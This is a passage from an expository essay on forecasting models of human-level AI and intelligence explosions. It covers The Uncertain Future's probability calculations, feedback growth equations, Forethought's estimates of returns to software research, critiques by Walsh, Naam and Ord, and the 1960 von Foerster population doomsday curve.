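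Only one of the three quantities, computing per dollar, changes over time. It grows according to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and gradually approaches a ceiling. Users set the ceiling indirectly by estimating when Moore's law will end. Ten years of uncertainty in that date is five doublings, or a factor of 32 in the ceiling. In this example, hardware has nearly reached its ceiling by 2060, so the 81% also holds for 2065.

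The user enters a probability distribution for the date when there will be enough knowledge of neuroscience. With a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the natural logarithm of the years since 1950, the probability of enough knowledge is 65% by 2060 and 71% by 2065. If the knowledge is still lacking in 2060, the probability of acquiring it in the next five years is therefore a little over one in six.

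**Other kinds of AI.** The Uncertain Future groups all AI designs that aren't brain-like into one category, and the user enters a probability distribution for its arrival, here 40% by 2060 and 44% by 2065. *A6 Math* adds this probability to that of brain-like AI, then subtracts the product of the two so that futures with both kinds aren't counted twice.

**Faster research.** People might become better researchers through genetic selection of embryos over several generations, or through other enhancement. *A9 Math* measures the effect in "research years", where one research year is the work that 100,000 ordinary researchers do in a year. In each calendar year the number of research years is

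A × (100,000 + S) ÷ 100,000

A is the factor by which other enhancement improves everyone, and S is the number of ordinary researchers equivalent to the embryo-selected ones. Nobody contributes to S before the age of 20. If parents conceive 2,000 selected future researchers a year from 2035, each equivalent to four ordinary ones, then by 2059 five yearly groups are at work and S is 40,000. If A has risen to 1.15 by then, 2059 counts as 1.15 × 1.4, or 1.61, research years.

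As A rises smoothly from 1 in 2010, about 55 research years pass in the 50 calendar years to 2060. AI research is then five years ahead of schedule, so the probability of AI by 2060 equals what the calculation would otherwise give for 2065. This shift moves everything forward, including hardware. It also relies on the strong assumption, which *A9 Math* states openly, that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. If extra researchers duplicate one another's work, the gain is smaller than five years.

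Disasters in the model are nuclear wars or other events large enough to halt scientific progress. *A8 Math* gives each imagined world a fixed "disaster-proneness", which makes it more or less dangerous than expected throughout its history. Suppose the typical rate of nuclear war is 0.3% a year, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. At exactly 0.3%, the probability of a war within 50 years is 14%. Averaged over all the possible worlds, it is 20%, because dangerous worlds raise the average more than safe ones lower it. If a new rate were drawn at random every year instead, the probability would be 24%, because no world could then stay unusually safe for decades.

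Expert advice might not narrow this input much. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (National Academies, 2022) mentions two prominent computer scientists who argued about the probability of nuclear war in the coming year and could agree only that it was too high. A probability of 0.1% a year gives about 5% over 50 years, while 1% a year gives about 39%. The example uses 20% for nuclear war and 15% for all other disasters.

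| Step | Calculation | Probability by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AI | 0.90 × 0.81 × 0.65 | 47% |
| Any human-level AI, research at its normal pace | 0.47 + 0.40 − 0.47 × 0.40 | 68% |
| Any human-level AI, research five years ahead | 0.52 + 0.44 − 0.52 × 0.44 | 73% |
| Any disaster | 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.15 | 32% |
| AI or disaster | 0.73 + 0.32 − 0.73 × 0.32 | 82% |

The 0.52 in the third row is the probability of brain-like AI for 2065, calculated as 0.90 × 0.81 × 0.71. *A10 Math* describes the last step. The site repeated the calculation for every year to draw the final curve.

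### What the final probability refers to

The 82% is the probability of a "civilization-scale disruption", not of a singularity. *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, the help page for the final curve, defines this disruption as either human-level AI or a catastrophe that halts all scientific progress. A user who expects no AI but gives nuclear war an 82% chance would get the same result. The AI part covers only the first of the three probabilities, the arrival of human-level AI, and no variable represents a later acceleration or its size.

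According to its FAQ, The Uncertain Future stops at human-level AI because its developers believed such AI would transform the world, since people could copy it with all its learning and it might start an intelligence explosion. The calculation doesn't test this belief.

AI and disaster also compete to come first. Suppose that each is equally likely to be first in the futures where both would otherwise happen by 2060. Out of 100 futures in the example:

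- about 50 contain AI and no disaster
- 9 contain a disaster and no AI
- 23 would contain both
- 18 contain neither

A disaster that halts science prevents AI from arriving later, so AI arrives in only about half of the 23 cases. The probability that AI arrives before any disaster is therefore about 61%, rather than 73%. The total stays at 82% because it doesn't depend on which event comes first. Someone who gives a singularity a 30% chance once human-level AI has arrived would put its overall probability at 0.61 × 0.30, or about 18%.

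The effect is easy to calculate when both rates are constant. If AI arrives at rate a and disasters at rate d, the probability that AI comes first, and comes within time t, is

a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)t))

If AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 65% chance that AI arrives within 50 years and before any disaster. Without disasters, the chance would be 78%. If better diplomacy halves the disaster rate, the 65% rises to 71%, even though the yearly chance of AI is still 3%.

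### When the inputs depend on each other

The sums and products above treat nearly all the inputs as independent. According to *A9 Math*, the only exceptions in its calculation are quantities such as the effectiveness of embryo selection, which are perfectly correlated with themselves over time. If selection works unusually well in 2040, it also works unusually well in 2060, but this does not make fast progress in neuroscience any more likely.

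The developers criticised this assumption themselves in The Uncertain Future's FAQ. They point out that brain-like AI might require a copy of every individual neuron, which would take both more computing power and more neuroscience than people expected. If a coarse copy is enough, it would take less of both. So how detailed the copy must be affects two inputs that the calculation treats as unrelated.

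A Bayes net can represent this with one more variable, the level of detail required, and arrows from it to hardware and neuroscience. Suppose a coarse copy and a fine one are equally likely to be necessary. For a coarse copy, the probability of having enough hardware by 2060 is 98%, and the probability of having enough neuroscience is 90%. For a fine copy, they are 64% and 40%. The averages are still 81% and 65%, but the probability of having both rises from 53% to 57%, and the probability of brain-like AI rises from 47% to 51%. With averages of 81% and 65%, the probability of having both could be anywhere from 46% to 65%. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, worked out limits of this kind for several events at once.

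The range is much wider when there are more inputs with middling probabilities. The table covers three events that are each 50% likely. Its shared cause works like the easy or hard research in the earlier three-step chain. It makes each event 80% likely in half of all futures and 20% likely in the other half.

| Relationship between three 50% events | All three happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
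| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Shared cause (80% or 20% each) | 26% | 74% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. A shared cause makes it more likely that all the requirements for AI are met, but also more likely that all the routes to it fail. (If the events tend to exclude one another, the first column can even fall to zero.)

This is why the developers expected both very early AI and very long stagnation to be more probable than their model implied. A general tendency for technology to advance faster or slower than people think would affect every input. Suppose there are two routes to AI, each with two requirements of its own, and each requirement has a 10% chance of being met by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2070. If the requirements are independent, AI arrives by 2030 in 2.0% of futures and has not arrived by 2070 in 13%. Now suppose half of all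 futures are fast and half are slow. In a fast future, each requirement has a 20% chance of being met by 2030 and is certain to be met by 2070. In a slow one, the chances are zero and 60%. Each requirement's average chances are the same as before, but the probability of AI by 2030 nearly doubles to 3.9%, and the probability of no AI by 2070 rises to 20%.

The formula for other kinds of AI has a related flaw. *A6 Math* treats the arrival of brain-like AI and the arrival of other kinds as independent, but neither can happen if human-level AI is impossible. A user might give a probability of only 50% to human-level AI being possible, and 40% to the other kinds arriving by 2060. Brain-like AI would then have a probability of 26%, and the formula would give 56% for at least one of the two arriving, which is higher than the user's probability that human-level AI is possible. If the user gives that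 possibility 90%, as in the worked example, the error is only about two percentage points.

AI and disaster probably also share causes. According to the FAQ, enhanced researchers in the model speed up AI but not the technologies that could cause a catastrophe. If fast progress speeds up both, they occur together more often, and the probability that at least one occurs falls below 82%, though not below the 73% for AI alone.

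### The choice of variables in hindsight

Moore's law, the model's most detailed input, has developed roughly as the developers allowed for. The Conversation (2015) quoted the head of Intel as saying that the company's interval between chip generations was closer to two and a half years than to two. *Moore's law in peril and the future of computing* (Dacey, 2023) reports that the law still holds, but that further progress is harder and extremely expensive. Over 15 years, a doubling time of two and a half years instead of two reduces the total improvement from a factor of 181 to 64. A gradual approach to a ceiling represents this slowdown better than an abrupt end.

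The other half of the hardware condition is now out of date. The model treats the money available and the computing power needed as uncertain but constant from 2010 to 2070. Budgets for the largest AI projects have grown enormously since 2009. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in money would raise the probability of enough hardware from 81% to 96%, the same effect as a hundredfold improvement in chips. Better algorithms have also steadily reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance. The Uncertain Future included only one of the three trends behind the growth of effective compute, the improvement in chips.

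The model was also most detailed about brain simulation, a route that AI has not taken. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from data. They neither simulate a brain nor fit the FAQ's description of other AI, which programmers would design from a theory of intelligence. If they belong anywhere in the model, it is in that second category, for which the user entered only a date. A user who learned in 2015 that larger networks kept improving with more data and computing power could have changed this date by hand, but no input connected it to hardware or money.

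The developers looked to biology for faster research. The model's basic number of researchers stays at 100,000, however many people or companies enter the field. Embryo selection needs at least 20 years to have any effect, so a child conceived in 2026 could not join the research before 2046. AI has already begun to help. CFG, a European policy institute, notes that researchers use it to write code and run experiments, and that progress could compound as AI takes on more of the work. A continuous-time Bayes net could have included this loop, but the developers ended every imagined history at the arrival of human-level AI. In practice, AI systems took over part of the research before anyone agreed that they had reached that level.

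## When self-improvement accelerates: feedback equations and their thresholds

Whether progress speeds up after human-level AI arrives depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. The simplest models express this dependence in one equation:

X′ = gX^φ

X is the level of technology, X′ is its gain per year, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) sets the strength of the feedback. The percentage growth rate is X′/X, or gX^(φ−1), so each doubling of X takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, the later ones take the times shown below.

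| φ | Second doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 75 years | No end |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | No end |
| 1.5 | 0.71 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

When φ is below one, technology keeps growing but its growth rate falls. When φ is exactly one, growth is exponential. When φ is above one, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. X then reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. That date can still be far away, since if φ is 1.01 and the first doubling takes one year, it comes after about 145 years.

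Sandberg notes that economists have often chosen equations that rule out growth to infinity. Some have argued that only φ = 1 is plausible, because any other value makes knowledge start from zero or reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg finds this too strict. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists use it wherever it works. If a growth equation reaches infinity at some date, this shows only that something the equation leaves out must take over before that date. Some researchers estimate φ by fitting growth curves to world history, but models of self-improving AI require the value φ would have when AI does the research.

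### Solomonoff's model of 1985

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Ray Solomonoff was the first to discuss this kind of growth for AI that improves itself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines with roughly human problem-solving ability joining the world's computer scientists. He called the size of this partly artificial community c and the computing power that a dollar buys x, and set both to 1 at the start. They follow two equations:

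dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and the same money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second equation, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that the original community would double computing power per dollar every four years and a community twice as large would double it every two.

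Dividing the second equation by the first shows how x depends on c, and the two then combine into one:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the community grows as it would with φ = 2 and reaches infinity at a date that depends on R. If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys as much ability as the whole human community has.

| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's date for infinity | Exact solution |
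|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Spending a hundred times less delays the date less than fivefold, because falling prices eventually account for most of the growth. Most of the growth comes near the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, but has grown a hundredfold by 10.9 years. Solomonoff had this case in mind, guessing that ten thousand human-level machines would cost $100 million around 2025 and that people would spend $10 million a year on them. He considered infinity "a bit high", but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

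The model's weak point is that it holds A constant, so a scientist contributes as much to the thousandth improvement as to the first, however hard the remaining problems are. Solomonoff knew that his results depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, and wrote that for technologies not yet discovered he had only faith in past performance. His model also gives a date for each R but no probability, because it contains no uncertain quantities.

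### Returns to software research

Sceptics often argue that hardware would hold back an intelligence explosion because chip factories take years to build. Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore asked, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data.

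Whether self-improvement accelerates depends mainly on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when some other improvement is equally useful.

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. If r is 1.4, each doubling of software takes 64% more cumulative effort than the one before, since 2^(1/1.4) is 1.64. But each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce, so the workforce grows faster than the effort required. If r is 0.6, each doubling takes 3.2 times as much cumulative effort as the one before, so the effort required grows faster than the workforce. When r is exactly 1, the two grow at the same rate.

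In a follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden give a formula for the length of successive doublings. Each takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The number p measures how useful extra researchers are when they work at the same time. Their middle value of 0.3 means that twice as many researchers speed up progress by only 23%, because they duplicate one another's work and share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. In terms of the first equation, φ = 1 + p(1 − 1/r), so φ passes one exactly when r does.

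Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. If full automation initially makes progress eight times as fast, the next doubling takes about 11 days.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 21st doubling | First 20 doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 183 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 | Same length | 11 days | 228 days |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 5.7 days | 168 days |
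| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 1 day | 91 days |

At the old pace of one doubling every three months, twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement, would take five years. If r is 0.6, AI research gets a strong boost that fades, and progress is back to the old pace after 15 doublings, or about a year and a half. The formula reaches infinity after about 11 months if r is 1.2, and after about 100 days if r is 2.4.

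### The evidence for r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the research workforce. The best data come from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought adjusts this figure five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
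| More efficient training also produces more capable AI (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training also improve (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains on ever larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct measurement of r, and it comes from one branch of AI. The others rest on partial evidence and judgement, and they matter a lot because the result is so close to 1. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Forethought chose 2. With 1.7 and the same later steps, the final estimate would be about 1.0, which is the threshold. A separate calculation that leaves out gains in capability and counts only gains in the efficiency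 of running the same AI gives an r of 1 to 2.

### From a threshold to a probability

Since r is uncertain, Forethought gives it a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6. In such a distribution, equal ratios have equal probability, so r is as likely to lie between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 1.8 and 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, a range from a to b has length ln(b/a). If a is below 1 and b above it, the part above 1 has length ln b, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Therefore

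P(r exceeds 1) = ln b / ln(b/a)

For Forethought's range, this gives a 58% probability (1.28 divided by 2.20) that progress accelerates after the initial boost, at least for a while.

The range has a midpoint of 1.2 and extends by a factor of three each way. The probability would be 72% if the range extended by a factor of only 1.5, from 0.8 to 1.8, and 54% if it extended by a factor of ten. Greater uncertainty about r thus moves the probability towards 50%. Moving the midpoint has a larger effect. With a midpoint of 0.8 and the original factor of three, the probability is 40%. The 58% therefore mostly reflects a best guess for r that is slightly above 1 and very uncertain.

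### Simulating the size of the explosion

Progress could accelerate only briefly, so Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much progress would occur. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Their results depend on three uncertain quantities.

Forethought estimates that the **initial speed-up** is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers were asked how much an AI workforce would speed up progress, and their answers implied about 10 times for software when they judged the overall effect and 28 times when they judged separate sources of speed-up. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median than any of these, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

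**The returns to software research** have the range of 0.4 to 3.6.

**The distance to the limits of software** is between 6 and 16 factors of ten, with every value in that range equally likely. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in learning over a lifetime, or two to six factors of ten allowing for uncertainty. Software might also learn better than a brain, for example through more and better data or learning rules that biology can't use, which adds another four to ten factors. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the whole distance is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress.

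The fourth and less important input is p, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each of the four inputs. The program then repeatedly doubles the software, adds the time this took to the total, calculates the length of the next doubling, and lowers r. It lowers r by the same amount each time, set so that r reaches zero exactly at the limit, where progress stops.

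Most of the simulated explosions are modest because r falls as progress approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 one-sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on. At the median distance of 11 years, that happens after less than two years' worth of progress. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating until almost eight years' worth has been made. With every input at its middle value, the first year brings about as much progress as four years at the old rate.

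The results measure overall AI progress, which has recently come half from software and half from computing power. The model holds computing power constant, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

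Forethought rounds the first column to about 60% and 20% and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. The 57% and the 58% for r above 1 refer to different events. A run with an r of 0.8 and an initial speed-up of 32 can fit three years of progress into one without accelerating further. A run with an r of 1.2 and an initial speed-up of 2 accelerates but still falls short of three years of progress in one. In 40% of runs, the limit is less than ten years' worth of progress away, so those runs cannot achieve ten years of progress at any speed.

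In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The probability of three years of AI progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Forethought thinks this is because that version starts further from the limit and uses a higher r.

All these probabilities are conditional on full automation and on nobody pausing to check the new systems for safety. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of full automation by 2040 would multiply 0.70 by 57% to get a 40% chance that it arrives by then and leads to three years of progress in one year. The same calculation gives 13% for ten years of progress in one. METR's question about six years of progress in two involves the same pace as three years in one, but for twice as long.

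### Are the ranges too narrow?

In an online discussion, one reader objected that the paper's presentation was more formal than the evidence for its inputs justified. Forethought estimated, for instance, that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and that fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm might multiply efficiency by another 3 to 30. The reader asked why these numbers couldn't be in the thousands or millions, since known physical laws barely restrict them.

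Davidson largely accepted this point. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess at such gains. He agreed that the true uncertainty about the limit was wider than in his simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He defended the simulation because other people could see exactly what he had assumed and put in their own numbers. He also thought the rough guesses contained some information, since the experts might have found no large gains beyond the brain.

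Another reader noticed that the individual upper estimates added up to 14 factors of ten beyond the brain, whereas Forethought had used 10. The reader also pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight factors of ten between 1969 and 2005, so such large gains have some precedent. Davidson then reran the simulation with an upper bound of 16. The probability of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the probability of 15 years in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

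So the criticism hardly affects the question of whether AI progress would accelerate sharply, but it matters a lot for the most extreme outcomes, the ones most people would call a singularity.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, many of them might have to wait to run their tests. Davidson and Houlden's treatment of this problem depends on the assumption that labour and computing power have an elasticity of substitution of 1. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At a value of 1, with both inputs equally important, total research input is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stays fixed, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the research input, and a million times as much gives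 a thousand times, with no upper limit.

With an elasticity of 0.5 the picture changes completely. Research input is then

1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

where L is labour and C is computing power, both starting at 1. If C stays at 1, a hundred times as much labour raises the input to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Better software would soon stop speeding up research, whatever r had been in the past.

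In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data from four leading AI companies and got conflicting results from two methods. When they counted all the computing power the companies used for research, labour and computing power looked like substitutes, which would allow an explosion. When they instead counted how many experiments at the scale of the largest current models that computing power could run, the two looked like complements, as in the second formula. Companies have far more computing power than ten years ago, but the largest models have grown along with it, so, as Forethought also notes, companies can't run more experiments at that scale. Which result applies therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from smaller experiments.

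Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them over time. Researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress only 40% more slowly. That suggests a fairly weak bottleneck, but it is a guess about a tenfold change, whereas full automation as Forethought defines it would multiply research labour by 900.

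### Diminishing returns

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expects AI to surpass human intelligence but doubts that runaway growth would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he points out that a system can keep improving itself forever without improving much in total. If its ability starts at 100 and successive generations add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, it never reaches 200. AI research has often followed this pattern, with easy gains at first and great difficulty later.

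Walsh's example shows that self-improvement can continue forever without causing an explosion, but it doesn't show that the gains will shrink that fast. The model with r also has diminishing returns, and its outcome depends on whether they diminish faster than the AI workforce grows. Walsh's example corresponds to a low r or a nearby limit. He also argues that such limits may exist and need not be far above human intelligence, which is a good reason to treat the distance to the limit as very uncertain.

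Another argument, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't improved how they learned. People had made all the improvements to the learning method. That evidence is now out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. Anthropic adds that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

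His argument from computational complexity is weaker. The computation needed for some problems grows so fast with their size that even exponential improvement in computers would not solve them, and some problems have no general solution at all. But today's researchers face the same limits, and AI only has to do better than they do to speed up AI research.

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and asks how strong the effect is. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 marks the point where it does, the present loop would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's main reasons:

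- AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each gain in AI ability should speed up research by less than the gain before.
- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money.
- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

The last point is doubtful. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of its four measures of AI capability, and Smith quotes an assessment of Anthropic in which METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration there. That assessment relies on non-public data. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but with diminishing returns, since each unit of progress required more resources. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superhuman within a few years,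 because in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times.

Naam's estimate also differs from Forethought's r because it describes research today, when people still do part of the work and a better AI speeds up only some of it. Forethought's r describes research after full automation, when a better AI would speed up all of it. Weak feedback now is compatible with an r above 1 later, although it does suggest that an explosion has not begun.

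Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists who, according to Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of these economists reach a less definite conclusion than Naam in a research note for METR (2026). They discuss how shortages of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They consider their estimates of the model's inputs very loose. The most uncertain input is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is also the main uncertainty in r.

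### The time for one round of improvement

Developers may have to train each new AI from scratch, which can take months, and a better idea can't speed up further progress until the new system is running. Eth and Davidson answer that AI could use some of its software gains to shorten training. Forethought tested this in another version of its simulation, in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The probabilities stayed almost the same, at 57% for three years of progress in one year and 19% for ten years of progress in one year. But this version sets no minimum training time, so if progress became 16 times as fast, a four-month training run would have to finish in about a week.

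The philosopher Toby Ord puts this delay at the centre of his analysis. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity only if the time for one round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. (He uses the letter r for the exponent φ, not for the returns to software research.)

He first shows that even without delays, growth can be faster than exponential and never reach infinity. The equation X′ = gX^φ rules this out, because every φ above one leads to a singularity. But if X is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another, then X′ = X log X. The growth rate rises forever, but X is finite at every date.

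Ord tells the cases apart by adding up the time each small step takes. If X grows at a rate f(X), a step of size dX takes dX/f(X), so the time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(X). For f(X) = X², starting from 1, the total is 1. The total is infinite for X log X but finite for X(log X)², which grows only slightly faster.

Functions like X log X are rare exceptions when improvement is continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. If f(X) = X² again and each round takes one year, the system adds the square of its ability every year. Starting from 1, its ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. The continuous equation would have reached infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, ability never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds come before any date and each adds a finite amount.

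Ord proves that a singularity can occur only if all the rounds of self-improvement take a finite total time and ability grows without limit over those rounds.

| Time per round, in years | Gain per round | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | The square of current ability | No |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | Any finite amount | No, these times have no finite total |
| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 1 unit | Yes, after two years |
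| 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … units | No, the gains total only 2 units |

The last row is a version of Walsh's example. In the third row, the gains don't grow, and the shrinking time per generation alone produces the singularity. Larger gains in one generation need not shorten the next, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also notes.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the instructions and tools around an AI may take seconds, but improvements of this kind alone would soon run out. Better methods for the main training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI might shorten each of these times considerably, but each probably has a minimum.

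Ord therefore expects a different growth curve if each round improves AI by a constant percentage. Progress is exponential at first, at the rate human researchers achieve. As AI takes over and shortens the rounds, growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

An observer could easily mistake the second of these phases for the approach to a singularity. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, ability would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. Measurements over a short period can't show what happens later, and Ord counts an r above 1 over such a period as only limited evidence for an explosion. He recommends that AI companies measure their generation times and suggests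 that governments might require them to report the figures.

Even a true singularity in a measurement may mean little. Suppose we measure an AI by the average number of tasks it completes between mistakes. At 99% reliability the number is 100, at 99.9% it is 1,000, and at 100% it is infinite. An AI that reached 100% would be perfect at those tasks but might still be unable to do others.

None of this makes rapid change less likely, because a technological singularity doesn't require the equations to reach infinity. Davidson and Houlden's results don't depend on an infinity either, since their model limits how far software can improve. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, more than three times the pace in METR's question.

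## Fitting random growth models to historical data

Researchers can also estimate φ without modelling AI, by fitting growth equations to centuries of data on population or economic output and extending the result into the future. On this view, an AI singularity would be one more acceleration in a series that began long before computers. This approach requires no guesses about chips or algorithms, but it works only if the past pattern continues.

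### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". In most species, they argued, crowding slows growth because animals compete. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

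N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population in year t. It roughly doubles whenever the time left before 2026.87 halves, and it becomes infinite at that date. The curve solves the equation X′ = gX^φ with φ of about 2, which is above the threshold for a finite-time singularity. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%. The table compares it with later population figures, rounded from United Nations estimates.

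| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the original article gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way.

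People disagree about when the formula failed. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, says that the hyperbolic trend ended around 1970. But Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. A historian whom Gibbs interviewed says the formula stopped being accurate in about 1993.

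These dates are compatible because some refer to the population's growth rate and others to its size. Under the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.7% in 1970 to 2.1% in 1980 and nearly 13% in 2019. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population was already above the curve when its growth began to slow, so the curve did not overtake it until the mid-1990s. Until then, the forecast would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the population's size.

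The margin of five and a half years also shows that a precise fit can mislead. It measures how well the data determine the date if the curve is right, but leaves out the possibility that growth will stop following the curve. Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did not, but the article proposed holding the population steady by limiting births. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected social, biological or ecological limits to prevent it.

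### A critical date and a sequence of growth modes

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette extended the approach to economic output and financial indices. Their fits to population and output both gave a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. They also fitted curves with waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches, which can represent booms and slumps.

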